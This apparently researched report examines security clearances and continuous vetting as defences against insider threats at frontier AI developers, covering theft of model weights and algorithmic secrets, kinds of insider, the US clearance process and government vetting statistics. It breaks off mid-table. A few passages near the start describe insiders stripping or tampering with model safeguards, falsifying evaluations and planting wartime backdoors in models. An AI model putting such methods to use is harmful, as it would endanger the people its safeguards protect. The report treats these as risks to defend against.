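# Security Clearances and Continuous Vetting as a Defence for Advanced AI Development

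## Insiders at AI developers and what vetting is meant to do

Personnel vetting means checking, before and during employment, whether an organisation can trust a person with a position. Governments use it to protect state secrets. Its best-known form is the security clearance, an official decision that someone is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Since about 2024, researchers and former officials have argued over whether the same methods should cover the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies hold secrets that foreign governments and commercial rivals want, and thousands of their employees have access to some of those secrets.

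An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets, whether or not they are suspected of wrongdoing. Britain's National Protective Security Authority used the term only for the few people who posed a heightened risk until 2023, when it widened the definition to the entire workforce, according to Paul Martin's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Insider threat is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, whether deliberately, under pressure or by carelessness.

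### What an insider could take or damage

The asset that draws most attention is the file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A thief can also remove the developer's safety training. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, described how his group had done this to Llama 2, a model whose weights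 Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars.

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which helps the defender a little because copying them is easier to notice than copying a document. Most staff can also use a model through an interface without reading the weights file. These protections depend on the developer keeping copies in few places. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to confine them to data centres.

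Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, are much less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, reports that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can convey some of them. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, better methods cut the computing power needed to one-eighth in two years. The estimate covers better methods in general, so it overstates what a thief would have gained in those years, because developers published most of their advances until recently. They have since largely stopped, which is why the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued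 in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that these secrets needed protection even sooner than the weights did. He thought they could be protected because he had heard that trading firms keep methods secret that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

Source code is larger than an idea but much smaller than a set of weights. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that someone who steals a chip design still has to build the hardware, whereas someone who steals AI code can quickly put it to new use.

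An insider can also do damage without taking anything. The people who maintain a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop it from helping with (say) a weapon, can tamper with them. Evaluation results show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, so they would give a thief a list of weak points, and a saboteur who falsified them might get a dangerous model released. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sabotage alone could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The company may have little commercial reason to look for sabotage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime, which does not reduce the developer's peacetime profits.

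Insiders may also seek executives' plans for products, strategy and dealings with governments. Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recorder in a room where leaders discussed these subjects, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

### Five kinds of insider

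People misuse access for different reasons, and the reason largely decides what a check could find, and when.

Some insiders act alone, stealing or leaking out of greed, grievance, ambition or a belief that the public ought to know. They may have no foreign contacts or unexplained payments to discover. Some have a troubled history that a background check would find, while others join honestly and decide to steal or leak years later.

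A recruited employee has agreed to work for somebody else, usually for money or advancement. RAND lists this route as "bribes and cooperation". It may not look like espionage at first. Aschenbrenner, for example, imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to a researcher who knew the secrets. Recruitment can also be hard to distinguish from theft that an employee starts on his own. In March 2024, prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to Axios's report on the indictment, he began in 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer. It is hard to tell from outside whether the offer prompted the alleged theft or gave him an opportunity to do something he was already willing to do.

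Coerced employees act under threat. A criminal may blackmail them with compromising material, or an authoritarian government may pressure one of its citizens abroad or their family at home. These employees can have excellent records and no wish to betray anyone, so even an accurate check of their character would pass them.

A planted applicant takes the job in order to spy. RAND calls this "candidate placement". The applicant already intends to spy when applying, so a check before hiring could uncover that intent, though an intelligence service will have done its best to hide it.

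Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count staff who carelessly let things slip in casual conversation, at conferences or among friends as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot remove. Investigating these employees' loyalty does not address the risk, because they mean no harm. Training helps, and so does "need to know", the rule that even a trusted person gets only the access the job requires, which limits what staff can reveal by accident.

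Comparisons of how common or dangerous the five are have so far relied on expert judgement rather than counts of incidents. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, and those who addressed the question generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. However, only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, and opinions varied widely on the feasibility of bribery, extortion and planted candidates. Participants in the 2026 study agreed more closely, rating human routes to algorithmic secrets as highly feasible for every class of adversary, even amateurs.

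### Clearance, vetting and monitoring

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Companies cannot issue clearances, and most of what an AI developer wants to protect is not classified, so a clearance affects access to it only if the developer or the law requires one. Even then, a clearance only makes a person eligible, and access still depends on their need to know.

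Vetting means checking a person's background, such as their criminal record, debts, past jobs or foreign ties. Employers can do some of this without the government, though Aschenbrenner argued that only the state has the authority to subject staff to intense vetting and to threaten prison for leaks. Within the British government, the term covers the full range of defensive measures before and after recruitment, while elsewhere it mostly means screening applicants. Martin, in the RUSI commentary, would drop the term altogether. The broader sense is more useful for AI developers because most people with access on any given day have already been hired. It includes continuous vetting, which consists of automated checks of official and commercial records on people who have passed initial vetting, with follow-up when something appears.

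Monitoring means watching staff conduct through their use of systems and premises and through reports from colleagues and managers. Suppose an engineer falls deep into debt, starts downloading files unrelated to her project, and tells a friend at work that she is frightened. The debt may surface through continuous vetting, and the downloads will be in the developer's own logs, if anyone reads them. No database records her fear, so the security staff will learn of it only if the friend reports it. Martin regards colleagues and managers as often the best detectors of insider risk, and sometimes the only ones. He also points out that the rest of the evidence is scattered among personnel, legal, audit and computer-security departments that may never share it with each other.

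Someone who calls for "clearances" at AI laboratories may want the background investigation, the surveillance that comes with secret work, the criminal penalties, or all three. Each would catch different people, so judging a proposal requires knowing which of them it includes.

### How vetting could lower the risk

The simplest way vetting can reduce insider risk is to reject untrustworthy applicants. This works when an applicant's past contains something disqualifying and the investigator finds it. Finding nothing adverse in official records is not evidence that an applicant has behaved well, still less that they will continue to.

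Vetting may also act as a deterrent. People who expect an employer or a government to investigate them may not apply, or may abandon a plan they had begun to form. This effect could be large, but it is very hard to measure because there is no case to record when someone is deterred. It should also be weakest against people who are being coerced, because they fear something worse than discovery.

Repeat vetting is meant to catch changes in people, but the gaps between reviews can be long. In Britain, an ordinary Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years, the highest level can run for seven, and backlogs lengthen both intervals. Automated checks are meant to close such gaps, but it is difficult to know which changes to look for. Martin finds little solid evidence about which behaviours come before insider harm, and he writes that the long lists of warning signs in some guides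 to personnel security appear to rest on "little more than guesswork".

Finally, a vetting result can prompt somebody to act, by helping the person or by removing their access. An employee with a gambling debt or a threatened relative is a danger partly because they are facing the problem alone, and an employer who learns of it early may be able to relieve the pressure. Nevo wants clear procedures for AI company staff to turn to government agencies when they receive threats. If reporting a threat to an employer ends people's careers, many will keep quiet, and the vetting system will have made them easier to control.

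Catching an insider early matters more with model weights than with many state secrets. Unmasking a spy in a foreign ministry after five years is a poor result, but it stops the flow of documents. An insider needs to take model weights only once. By 2024, RAND could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. Late discovery is more useful with algorithmic secrets, because developers keep producing new ones.

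### How the question became pressing

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels for AI developers, from Security Level 1 (SL1), enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL3 was the first level designed to address insiders, and RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and had seen the study's interim version, guessed in his talk that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, which would put them just short of a serious defence against their own staff.

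Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with "basically no background-checking", and called for clearances, extreme vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. He also thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough, which would leave far fewer people to vet and monitor. RAND's experts disagreed about whether to limit access to model weights in a similar way. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Many young companies had not yet considered these questions. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised smaller firms, told Axios that some "just haven't thought about it at all".

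*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the boldest claim, that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Public evidence can neither confirm nor refute this. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a short list of known cases is weak reassurance, though it is equally weak evidence that every laboratory has been penetrated.

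Aschenbrenner had conceded that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good, but he feared the theft of a later system that could automate AI research itself. By 2026, models had moved a long way in that direction, which raised the stakes. In July of that year, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension of the security levels, with vetting to government standards only at the top two. A jury convicted Ding the same year. After the OpenAI arrest in October, FBI director Kash Patel said in the Department of Justice announcement that protecting American "super intelligence" work was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

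Most of those who called for government-grade security assumed that vetting works. It may work well on one kind of insider and hardly at all on another. A background investigation can stop a planted applicant, but it can do nothing about an engineer who comes under pressure three years later because the police have detained a brother. An alert about an employee's debt is of little use if it arrives a month after the model weights were stolen. The evidence for each measure has to show which kinds of insider it works on and how soon.

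## How a clearance is granted and how continuous vetting works

The people who want government-grade vetting at AI developers mostly have the American clearance system in mind. That system starts with an investigation of a person's past, followed by continuous vetting for as long as they hold the position. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, does most of the vetting. It makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet on the 2025 fiscal year, *Personnel Vetting (PV)*.

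### From sponsorship to access

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor the government has approved for classified work, must sponsor them for a job that requires one, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants. An AI developer therefore cannot put its researchers through the process just because they handle valuable model weights. The researchers would need government work that requires a clearance, or the government would have to change the rules.

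Before anyone investigates the candidate, the agency rates the job by how much harm someone in it could do, and this rating determines how deep the investigation goes. A Secret clearance covers information whose release could cause "serious damage" to national security, and a Top Secret clearance covers information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The government is cutting its five tiers of investigation to three (low, moderate and high risk), according to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a fact sheet from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform. Secret jobs fall in the moderate tier and Top Secret jobs in the high tier.

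The candidate then gives fingerprints and completes a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, foreign travel, close associates and much else. For clearances, the questionnaire has long been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). A Personnel Vetting Questionnaire with simpler questions is replacing the SF-86 and two other forms after more than 30 years, but the change has barely begun. Officials collected a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), named after the reform programme that started in 2018. They plan to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027.

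Much of the process depends on honest answers. A deliberate lie on the form counts against the candidate whatever it hides, because officials treat it as a sign of how the person would handle secrets. A mistake need not disqualify the candidate. Under the personal conduct rules in ODNI (2017), officials can give credit to candidates who promptly correct an omission before anyone confronts them with it.

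An investigator checks the answers against records, asks about gaps and contradictions, and may interview the candidate and people who know them well. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add a medical examination, a psychological assessment or a polygraph test, whose accuracy is disputed. The investigator then writes a report but does not decide whether to grant the clearance.

An adjudicator, a trained official who took no part in the investigation, decides whether to grant the clearance. ODNI set out the criteria in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), under 13 headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information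 technology. Each heading lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may excuse them. For example, sympathy with a group that wants to overthrow the government may disqualify someone, but it counts for less if it was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest.

Adjudicators weigh all the reliable information they have about a person, good and bad, rather than adding up points. ODNI calls this the "whole-person concept". They consider how serious the conduct was, its circumstances, how recent and frequent it was, and how old the person was. They also consider whether the person took part voluntarily and why, whether they have changed, whether they are likely to do it again, and whether anyone could use it to pressure them. For a 35-year-old, a drug offence at 19 may therefore matter much less than a smaller offence last month.

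One serious problem or a pattern of minor ones can be enough to refuse a clearance, and any doubt counts against the candidate. ODNI bars adjudicators from holding mental health counselling alone against someone, or from refusing a person solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart. Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning or with conditions that reduce a particular risk. Walsh and colleagues note that, because these decisions depend heavily on judgement, one agency may accept a risk that another would not.

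The guidelines are better suited to finding weaknesses than disloyalty. ODNI concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An applicant planted by an intelligence service that has prepared a clean history for them may show none of these indicators. A loyal applicant who drinks too much and owes money will raise concerns under two guidelines.

After a favourable decision, the sponsoring agency still has to grant the clearance and apply the need-to-know rule to each piece of information. Agencies leave some people eligible but without access until a task requires it.

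### Processing times and early starts

Published processing times vary widely because they cover different parts of the process and different shares of the cases. Under an approach that Congress set in 2004, officials reported the average for the fastest 90% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council began moving to all cases in the spring of 2026. Its latest report gives these averages:

| Stage | Moderate risk (includes Secret) | High risk (includes Top Secret) | Cases covered |
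|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days | Agencies that supplied data |
| DCSA investigation, April–June 2026 | 49 days | 67 days | Fastest 90% |
| DCSA investigation, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | All |
| Whole process, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90% |

If high-risk investigations averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth of cases and 82 days with them, those slow cases must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months. A candidate whose history is hard to verify could easily be among them. The figures need some caution because the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives shorter times for the fastest 90% of investigations, 40 and 60 days, and the council does not explain the discrepancy. By either set of figures, investigations have become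 much faster since the summer of 2025, when the high-risk average was 157 days.

Most people start work well before the final decision. After an initial review of the questionnaire, fingerprints and the databases most likely to reveal problems, an agency may make a preliminary determination that lets the person start while the investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through federal vetting do not have to wait for the final decision. The estimate is rough because agencies supply the data individually and only about half responded in the previous quarter. The estimate also covers many jobs that don't involve classified information. DCSA's fact sheet lists about 91,200 interim decisions for contractors in the 2025 fiscal year.

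A preliminary determination can include temporary access to classified information, according to the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) from ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The agency can withdraw this access at any time, but doing so does not recover any secrets the person has already copied.

Early starts therefore weaken the defence against planted applicants. On the averages above, someone in a high-risk job could start about four months before the final decision, having passed only the checks that an intelligence service would find easiest to prepare for. That is a long time for a malicious employee to have access to model weights. An AI developer that copied the government's process could avoid this by keeping new staff away from the most sensitive systems until the full investigation ends, but this would leave highly paid researchers partly idle.

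### Which records continuous vetting reads

After a favourable decision, the agency enrols the person in continuous vetting. DCSA was checking about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors this way in fiscal year 2025. According to Walsh and colleagues, the system covers criminal and terrorism records, credit files, signs of suspicious transactions, trips abroad, public records, and information the employing agency holds. The number and type of checks depend on the risk of the job.

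Apart from the agency's own information, continuous vetting relies mostly on records that police, courts, lenders and border officials make for their own purposes. It can detect an event only after somebody has recorded it in a database that the system checks. A missed loan payment reaches such a database fairly soon, but a conversation in a hotel bar may never reach one.

The quickest source for arrests is the FBI's Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) service. The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints, compares them with other prints in its database, and sends a notice in real time if the person's criminal record changes. Because the service matches fingerprints, it should work even if the person gives a false name.

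Rap Back does not yet cover all contractors, and cleared staff at an AI company would normally be contractors. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it would start enrolling contractors on 1 April, beginning with those whose fingerprints it had held since May 2018 or later. People whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010 come next. DCSA has set no date for those with no fingerprints on file, who will have to provide them.

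The government is introducing continuous vetting in stages numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. Before stage 1.5, the automated checks covered criminal and terrorism records. Stage 1.5 added suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, according to DCSA's leaflet *Continuous Vetting*. People in national security positions are now at stage 1.5, and the Performance Accountability Council expects them to reach 2.0 in the 2028 fiscal year. Reaching 2.0 depends on a new computer system. Officials originally expected to finish it in 2019, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article for a clearance-jobs site. Older systems run the checks in the meantime.

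### From record to decision

An alert begins when an automated check finds a record that meets the system's criteria. DCSA's leaflet does not give the criteria, so an outsider cannot tell how large a debt or how serious a charge must be to trigger an alert. The self-reporting rules contain figures, such as 120 days for an overdue debt, but those govern what the person must disclose and may differ from the alert criteria.

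An analyst at DCSA then checks whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. The record may belong to somebody else with a similar name, or repeat something the person reported months ago. If the information is valid, new and in need of review, officials call it an actionable alert. Such an alert is not a finding of guilt, since an arrest can end without charges and a debt may come from a hospital bill that an insurer has been slow to pay.

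The employing agency compares the alert with its other information about the person, including self-reports, disciplinary records and concerns from supervisors or counterintelligence staff. Federal standards specify which issues require further investigation, and in those cases the agency must ask an authorised investigative service, usually DCSA, to carry it out. If an alert points to an imminent and serious threat, the agency must act immediately. Other cases may wait, and by mid-2026 a growing number of alerts were awaiting investigation.

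Investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator applies the same 13 guidelines as before. For people who already hold a clearance, ODNI also tells adjudicators to consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and fully, sought help, and followed professional advice. They also consider whether the person's behaviour has improved and whether the problem has been resolved or seems likely to be. The adjudicator also considers whether to suspend the clearance while the case is open. When the case closes, the person may keep the clearance, keep it with a warning or conditions, or lose it. Someone who loses it can usually ask for a review.

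These questions give people a reason to come forward. An engineer who tells the security office about a debt and arranges to repay it is in a stronger position than one who owes the same amount but waits for an alert. The approach suits problems that people can admit to and fix, but it gives less reason to confess to someone who has already passed a secret to a foreign government, since that could mean prison.

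### What cleared people must report

Because so many events leave no record, ODNI also requires cleared people to report on themselves. Its Security Executive Agent Directive 3, *Reporting Requirements* (2017), normally requires everyone it covers to get approval before private foreign travel. They must also report unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence service and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. The travel rule took effect for defence department contractors no later than August 2022, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*.

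People with Secret or Top Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, any debt more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and any attempt to trick, entice, blackmail or coerce them into giving up protected information. Those with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts and property, marriages, live-in partners and unusual windfalls of $10,000 or more. Under Directive 3, most reports are due before the event or as soon as possible afterwards. The 2024 standards set a firmer deadline of three business days for many changes.

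Those standards also require people in sensitive positions at moderate or high risk to report job offers from foreign nationals. If Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had held such a position in government, he would have had to report a Chinese start-up's offer to make him its chief technology officer. Investigators would have had a simple violation to prove if he did not, but the rule would not have made him more likely to disclose an offer he wanted to keep secret.

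Cleared people must also tell the agency if a cleared colleague refuses to follow security rules, shows unexplained wealth or heavy debt, abuses alcohol, misuses computer systems, or does anything else that casts doubt on their eligibility. This duty can bring in information that no database holds, but it depends on colleagues recognising a problem and being willing to get a friend into trouble. It also applies only among cleared staff, so at an AI developer where a handful of people hold clearances, most of a troubled engineer's colleagues would have no duty under Directive 3 to report anything.

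### The end of periodic reinvestigation

Until recently, cleared people also underwent a new background investigation every five to ten years. Jones cites a 2017 schedule of ten years for Secret and six years for Top Secret, intervals that officials had lengthened because of backlogs. DCSA ended these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The number that agencies scheduled had already fallen from 7,716 between January and March 2025 to 73 between April and June 2026.

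A presidential order still requires reinvestigation, but Jones explains that officials treat enrolment in an approved continuous vetting programme as meeting the requirement. Full reinvestigations also remain available for now to resolve serious concerns about a particular person. In May, DCSA (2026) replaced contractors' regular reinvestigations with an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance.

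The change should bring arrests and unpaid debts to light much sooner. Under the old schedule, someone who got into trouble a year after a Secret investigation and did not report it might not have been checked again for nine years. But a repeat investigation could also include interviews with the person and those who knew them, and a former partner or neighbour might mention drinking, resentment or an odd new friend. Investigators now follow up only when an alert or report gives them a reason, so a person who stays out of the databases and lies on the five-year questionnaire may never face that kind of interview again.

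Britain gives more weight to interviews and managers. Its developed vetting, the level for frequent, unsupervised access to top-secret material, includes checks of criminal, credit and Security Service records. The main part is a long interview in which a vetting officer goes through the candidate's finances, relationships and personal history. During the aftercare that follows clearance, staff must report changes such as a new partner or money trouble, and line managers contribute to regular security appraisals. A manager may notice a change of mood that would not appear in a credit file. But formal reviews are years apart, so much depends on whether the manager is attentive and willing to put a concern in writing.

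### One engineer's year

Suppose an engineer who works for an AI developer on a government contract holds a Top Secret clearance, and police arrest him for drunk driving. The police have a record of the arrest, and if they send his fingerprints to the FBI, the FBI has one too. If DCSA has enrolled him in Rap Back, it should then receive a notice almost at once. Otherwise, DCSA must rely on its other criminal record checks, which may take longer to show the arrest. The engineer must also report the arrest himself.

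Legal bills follow, and in April he stops paying two credit cards. His lenders know immediately, and they report the missed payments to credit agencies. Continuous vetting includes checks of those agencies' files. The engineer's specific duty to report an overdue debt begins only after 120 days, in August. An alert might come earlier or later than that, depending on criteria DCSA has not published. If he had borrowed from a friend or emptied his savings instead, he could be just as desperate for money without having any overdue debt to detect.

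In July he takes a holiday abroad. The airline and the border authorities record the journey, and stage 1.5 covers foreign travel. He should have submitted his itinerary and obtained approval before leaving, so officials can compare his plans with his actual journey. Travel records can show where he went and when he returned, but not whom he met.

During the holiday, a friendly consultant buys him dinner, asks about his work and offers him a well-paid advisory role. The consultant is recruiting for a foreign intelligence service. The databases that continuous vetting checks are unlikely to contain any record of the meeting. American counterintelligence officers might know about it if they were already watching the consultant. Otherwise the government depends on the engineer to report the offer, which he is required to do. He may not realise that the consultant is a spy, which is one reason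 the rules cover job offers from any foreign national.

In October, his manager passes him over for promotion. He grows bitter and tells colleagues that the company no longer deserves his loyalty. The company's personnel files or messaging system may contain traces of this, but the government's automated checks do not normally cover those records. A cleared colleague who thinks this behaviour casts doubt on his reliability has a duty to report it. An uncleared colleague can tell the company's security staff, who may or may not pass the concern on to the government.

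By the end of the year, an adjudicator might have the arrest, the debts and an approved holiday on file. If the engineer has reported his problems, sought treatment and agreed a repayment plan, the adjudicator could reasonably let him keep his clearance with a warning. The recruiter's offer and the engineer's bitterness would make the debts look much more dangerous, but neither is likely to be in the file unless somebody reports it. The engineer has a reason not to report the offer, because the arrest and the debts have already put his clearance at risk.

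If the adjudicator suspends the clearance anyway, the engineer loses access to classified material. He can still access the developer's unclassified model weights unless the company has made that access depend on his clearance.

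## What the government's own figures show

Continuous vetting finds many problems that nobody had reported. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, the Performance Accountability Council reports an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or about 4.5 a year. Across the 4.18 million people DCSA was checking, that rate would produce about 47,000 alerts each quarter. The council does not say how many of them involved espionage, leaks or sabotage.

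### What the alerts are about

By October 2021 DCSA had enrolled over 975,000 contractor staff and counted 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000 were actionable, according to slides it prepared for an advisory committee on contractor security (DCSA, 2021). The actionable alerts concerned 16,000 people, about 1.6% of those enrolled. The slides do not give the period the alerts cover, so these figures cannot be converted to a quarterly rate and compared with the newer one.

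The slides also contain the figure "43% not previously known". Since 19,000 is 43% of 44,000, this probably means that the person or somebody else had already reported the problems behind the other 57% of valid alerts. If so, the automated checks found new problems in the remaining 43%, although some of the people involved may have been slow to report them rather than hiding them.

The proportion seems to have changed little since. Alissa Czyz, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to over 100,000 between April and June 2025 (Czyz 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). An estimate of 47,000 new alerts would be a little under half of the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different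 quarters and may not cover exactly the same people. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from enrolling more people, from checking more kinds of records, and from worse behaviour.

Most of the contractor alerts in 2021 were criminal or financial, as one would expect from a system that checks police and credit records. The council's newer reports separate alerts only by whether officials already knew of the problem, so they do not show whether that mix changed after DCSA added checks on foreign travel and suspicious transactions.

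### How often people lose their clearance

The 2021 slides also imply that officials refused or revoked contractors' clearances in roughly 1% to 2% of about 181,000 decisions, though the slides' totals do not fully agree. The slides list five reasons: criminal conduct, finances, personal conduct, drugs, and alcohol. They do not list foreign influence or allegiance to the United States, the two guidelines that seem closest to espionage, but officials may have used those grounds in fewer cases.

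Those totals include applicants who never held a clearance, and the slides combine revocations that followed an automated alert with those that followed an employer's incident report. It is therefore impossible to tell how many people lost a clearance because of continuous vetting. The number was probably small compared with the 19,000 actionable alerts. Even the highest reading of the slides gives only about 4,000 refusals and revocations from all causes, so if the alerts and decisions cover similar periods, most alerts did not lead to either.

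Alerts can be useful even when few lead to revocations. An adjudicator may have given a warning, or the employee may have repaid the debt that triggered the alert. Others may have resigned before a decision, which would remove a risk without adding to the count of revocations. The slides have a category for cases in which officials lost jurisdiction, usually because the person no longer needed the clearance. The slides do not count suspensions, although suspending access is the fastest protection an agency has while it investigates.

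An agency that finds a concern may not act on it. In September 2026, Newhouse (2026) reported the conclusions of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*. The department disputed the suggestion that these employees had spent years in national security positions without proper vetting. Even so, the case shows why the number of concerns found is a poor measure of how many people had their access removed.

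### What "earlier" means

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The 2021 slides contain similar estimates, 2 years and 7 months for Top Secret and 7 years and 1 month for Secret, and make clear that these measure the time left until the next periodic reinvestigation. The gains are real for some individuals, but the estimates do not measure how long before a theft an alert would come.

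Suppose a contractor passes an investigation for a Secret clearance in 2020 and is due for another in 2030. Police arrest her in 2023, and an alert reaches DCSA within a week. The alert counts as seven years early, even if she copied a set of model weights the month before her arrest.

Much of the gain comes from the long intervals between the old reinvestigations. If problems arise at random points in a six-year interval and each triggers an immediate alert, the average alert will come three years before the next reinvestigation, which matches DCSA's estimate for high-risk jobs. For a ten-year interval, the same reasoning gives five years, but DCSA's estimate is seven. Problems may cluster soon after an investigation, or DCSA may calculate the gain differently. Either way, the average covers only the problems that the checks found, so a system that found one problem in a hundred could have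 the same average as one that found them all.

The comparison also assumes that nobody would have discovered the problem in the meantime. Over seven years, a supervisor might well have heard about an arrest, or the employee might have admitted to it, so the estimates are too high. But backlogs often delayed reinvestigations under the old system, which would make the estimates too low. They will become harder to interpret over time, because DCSA has abolished the reinvestigations that serve as their baseline.

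### A growing queue

An alert reduces risk only when somebody acts on it, and by mid-2026 DCSA was falling behind. Alert follow-ups waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA's total backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 that quarter, partly because the military and other agencies also requested more. The council's main report for the quarter puts the total at 121,000 and does not explain the difference.

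The most urgent alerts should not be in this queue, but an alert may not look urgent until somebody investigates it. An overdue loan could be the result of a divorce or the reason an employee has started talking to a foreign recruiter, and the credit file looks the same in both cases.

Delays in resolving alerts also affect people who have done nothing wrong. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reported in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had prevented some contractor staff from moving to new jobs or programmes. LaToya Coleman, head of security at the contractor MANTECH, asked DCSA to say how long alerts should take and to involve companies' own security officers in resolving them. A DCSA official replied that the agency was still collecting information on how it managed and resolved alerts. An open alert can delay an innocent employee's transfer, but it doesn't restrict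 a malicious employee's access in their current job unless an agency suspends that access.

In its report for April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council lowered its rating for risk management from "Fair" to "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, citing delays in improving continuous vetting. "Poor" means that a goal is far short of its performance targets or delivery dates, so the rating reflects the programme's lateness, not the number of spies that vetting missed. The council had enrolled 78% of everyone it intends to cover. People in national security positions were already enrolled, but 54% of staff in public trust positions that do not affect national security were, nine months after the original deadline for enrolling all of them.

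Enrolment figures can overstate how many people are being continuously vetted. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports, in a note on public trust staff, that when GAO surveyed agencies and contractors about the reforms, DCSA's director confirmed that the government was not yet continuously vetting everyone it had enrolled.

Much of the delay comes from the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the overdue computer system that stage 2.0 of continuous vetting depends on. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) acknowledged that the government could not complete the system as planned. Officials paused development in 2024 and now intend to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them entirely. The Department of War spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems between 2017 and 2024, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz judged the new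 cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, under which the department would finish development by the end of the 2027 fiscal year and retire the old equipment in 2028. Between April 2025 and January 2026, officials postponed at least 46% of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS.

These delays are a failure of one government programme and don't prove that continuous vetting is a bad idea. An AI developer with a few thousand employees would not need such a large system. But if the developer relied on DCSA to check its staff, alerts about them would go through the agency's old software and could wait in the same queue.

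### What GAO found in the data

Some of the published statistics are wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 figures that ODNI held on seven agencies for April to June 2024, and found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, or 63% in total. About half of the inaccurate figures were wrong by 50% or more. The seven agencies are responsible for reporting on over 90% of people with clearances, though they are not a random sample.

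The auditors' method was to take each agency's records of individual cases, recalculate the totals, and compare them with the figures ODNI was using. Some of the differences were very large:

| Agency | Statistic | Reported figure | Figure from case records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Top Secret investigations started, government staff | 51 | 6 |
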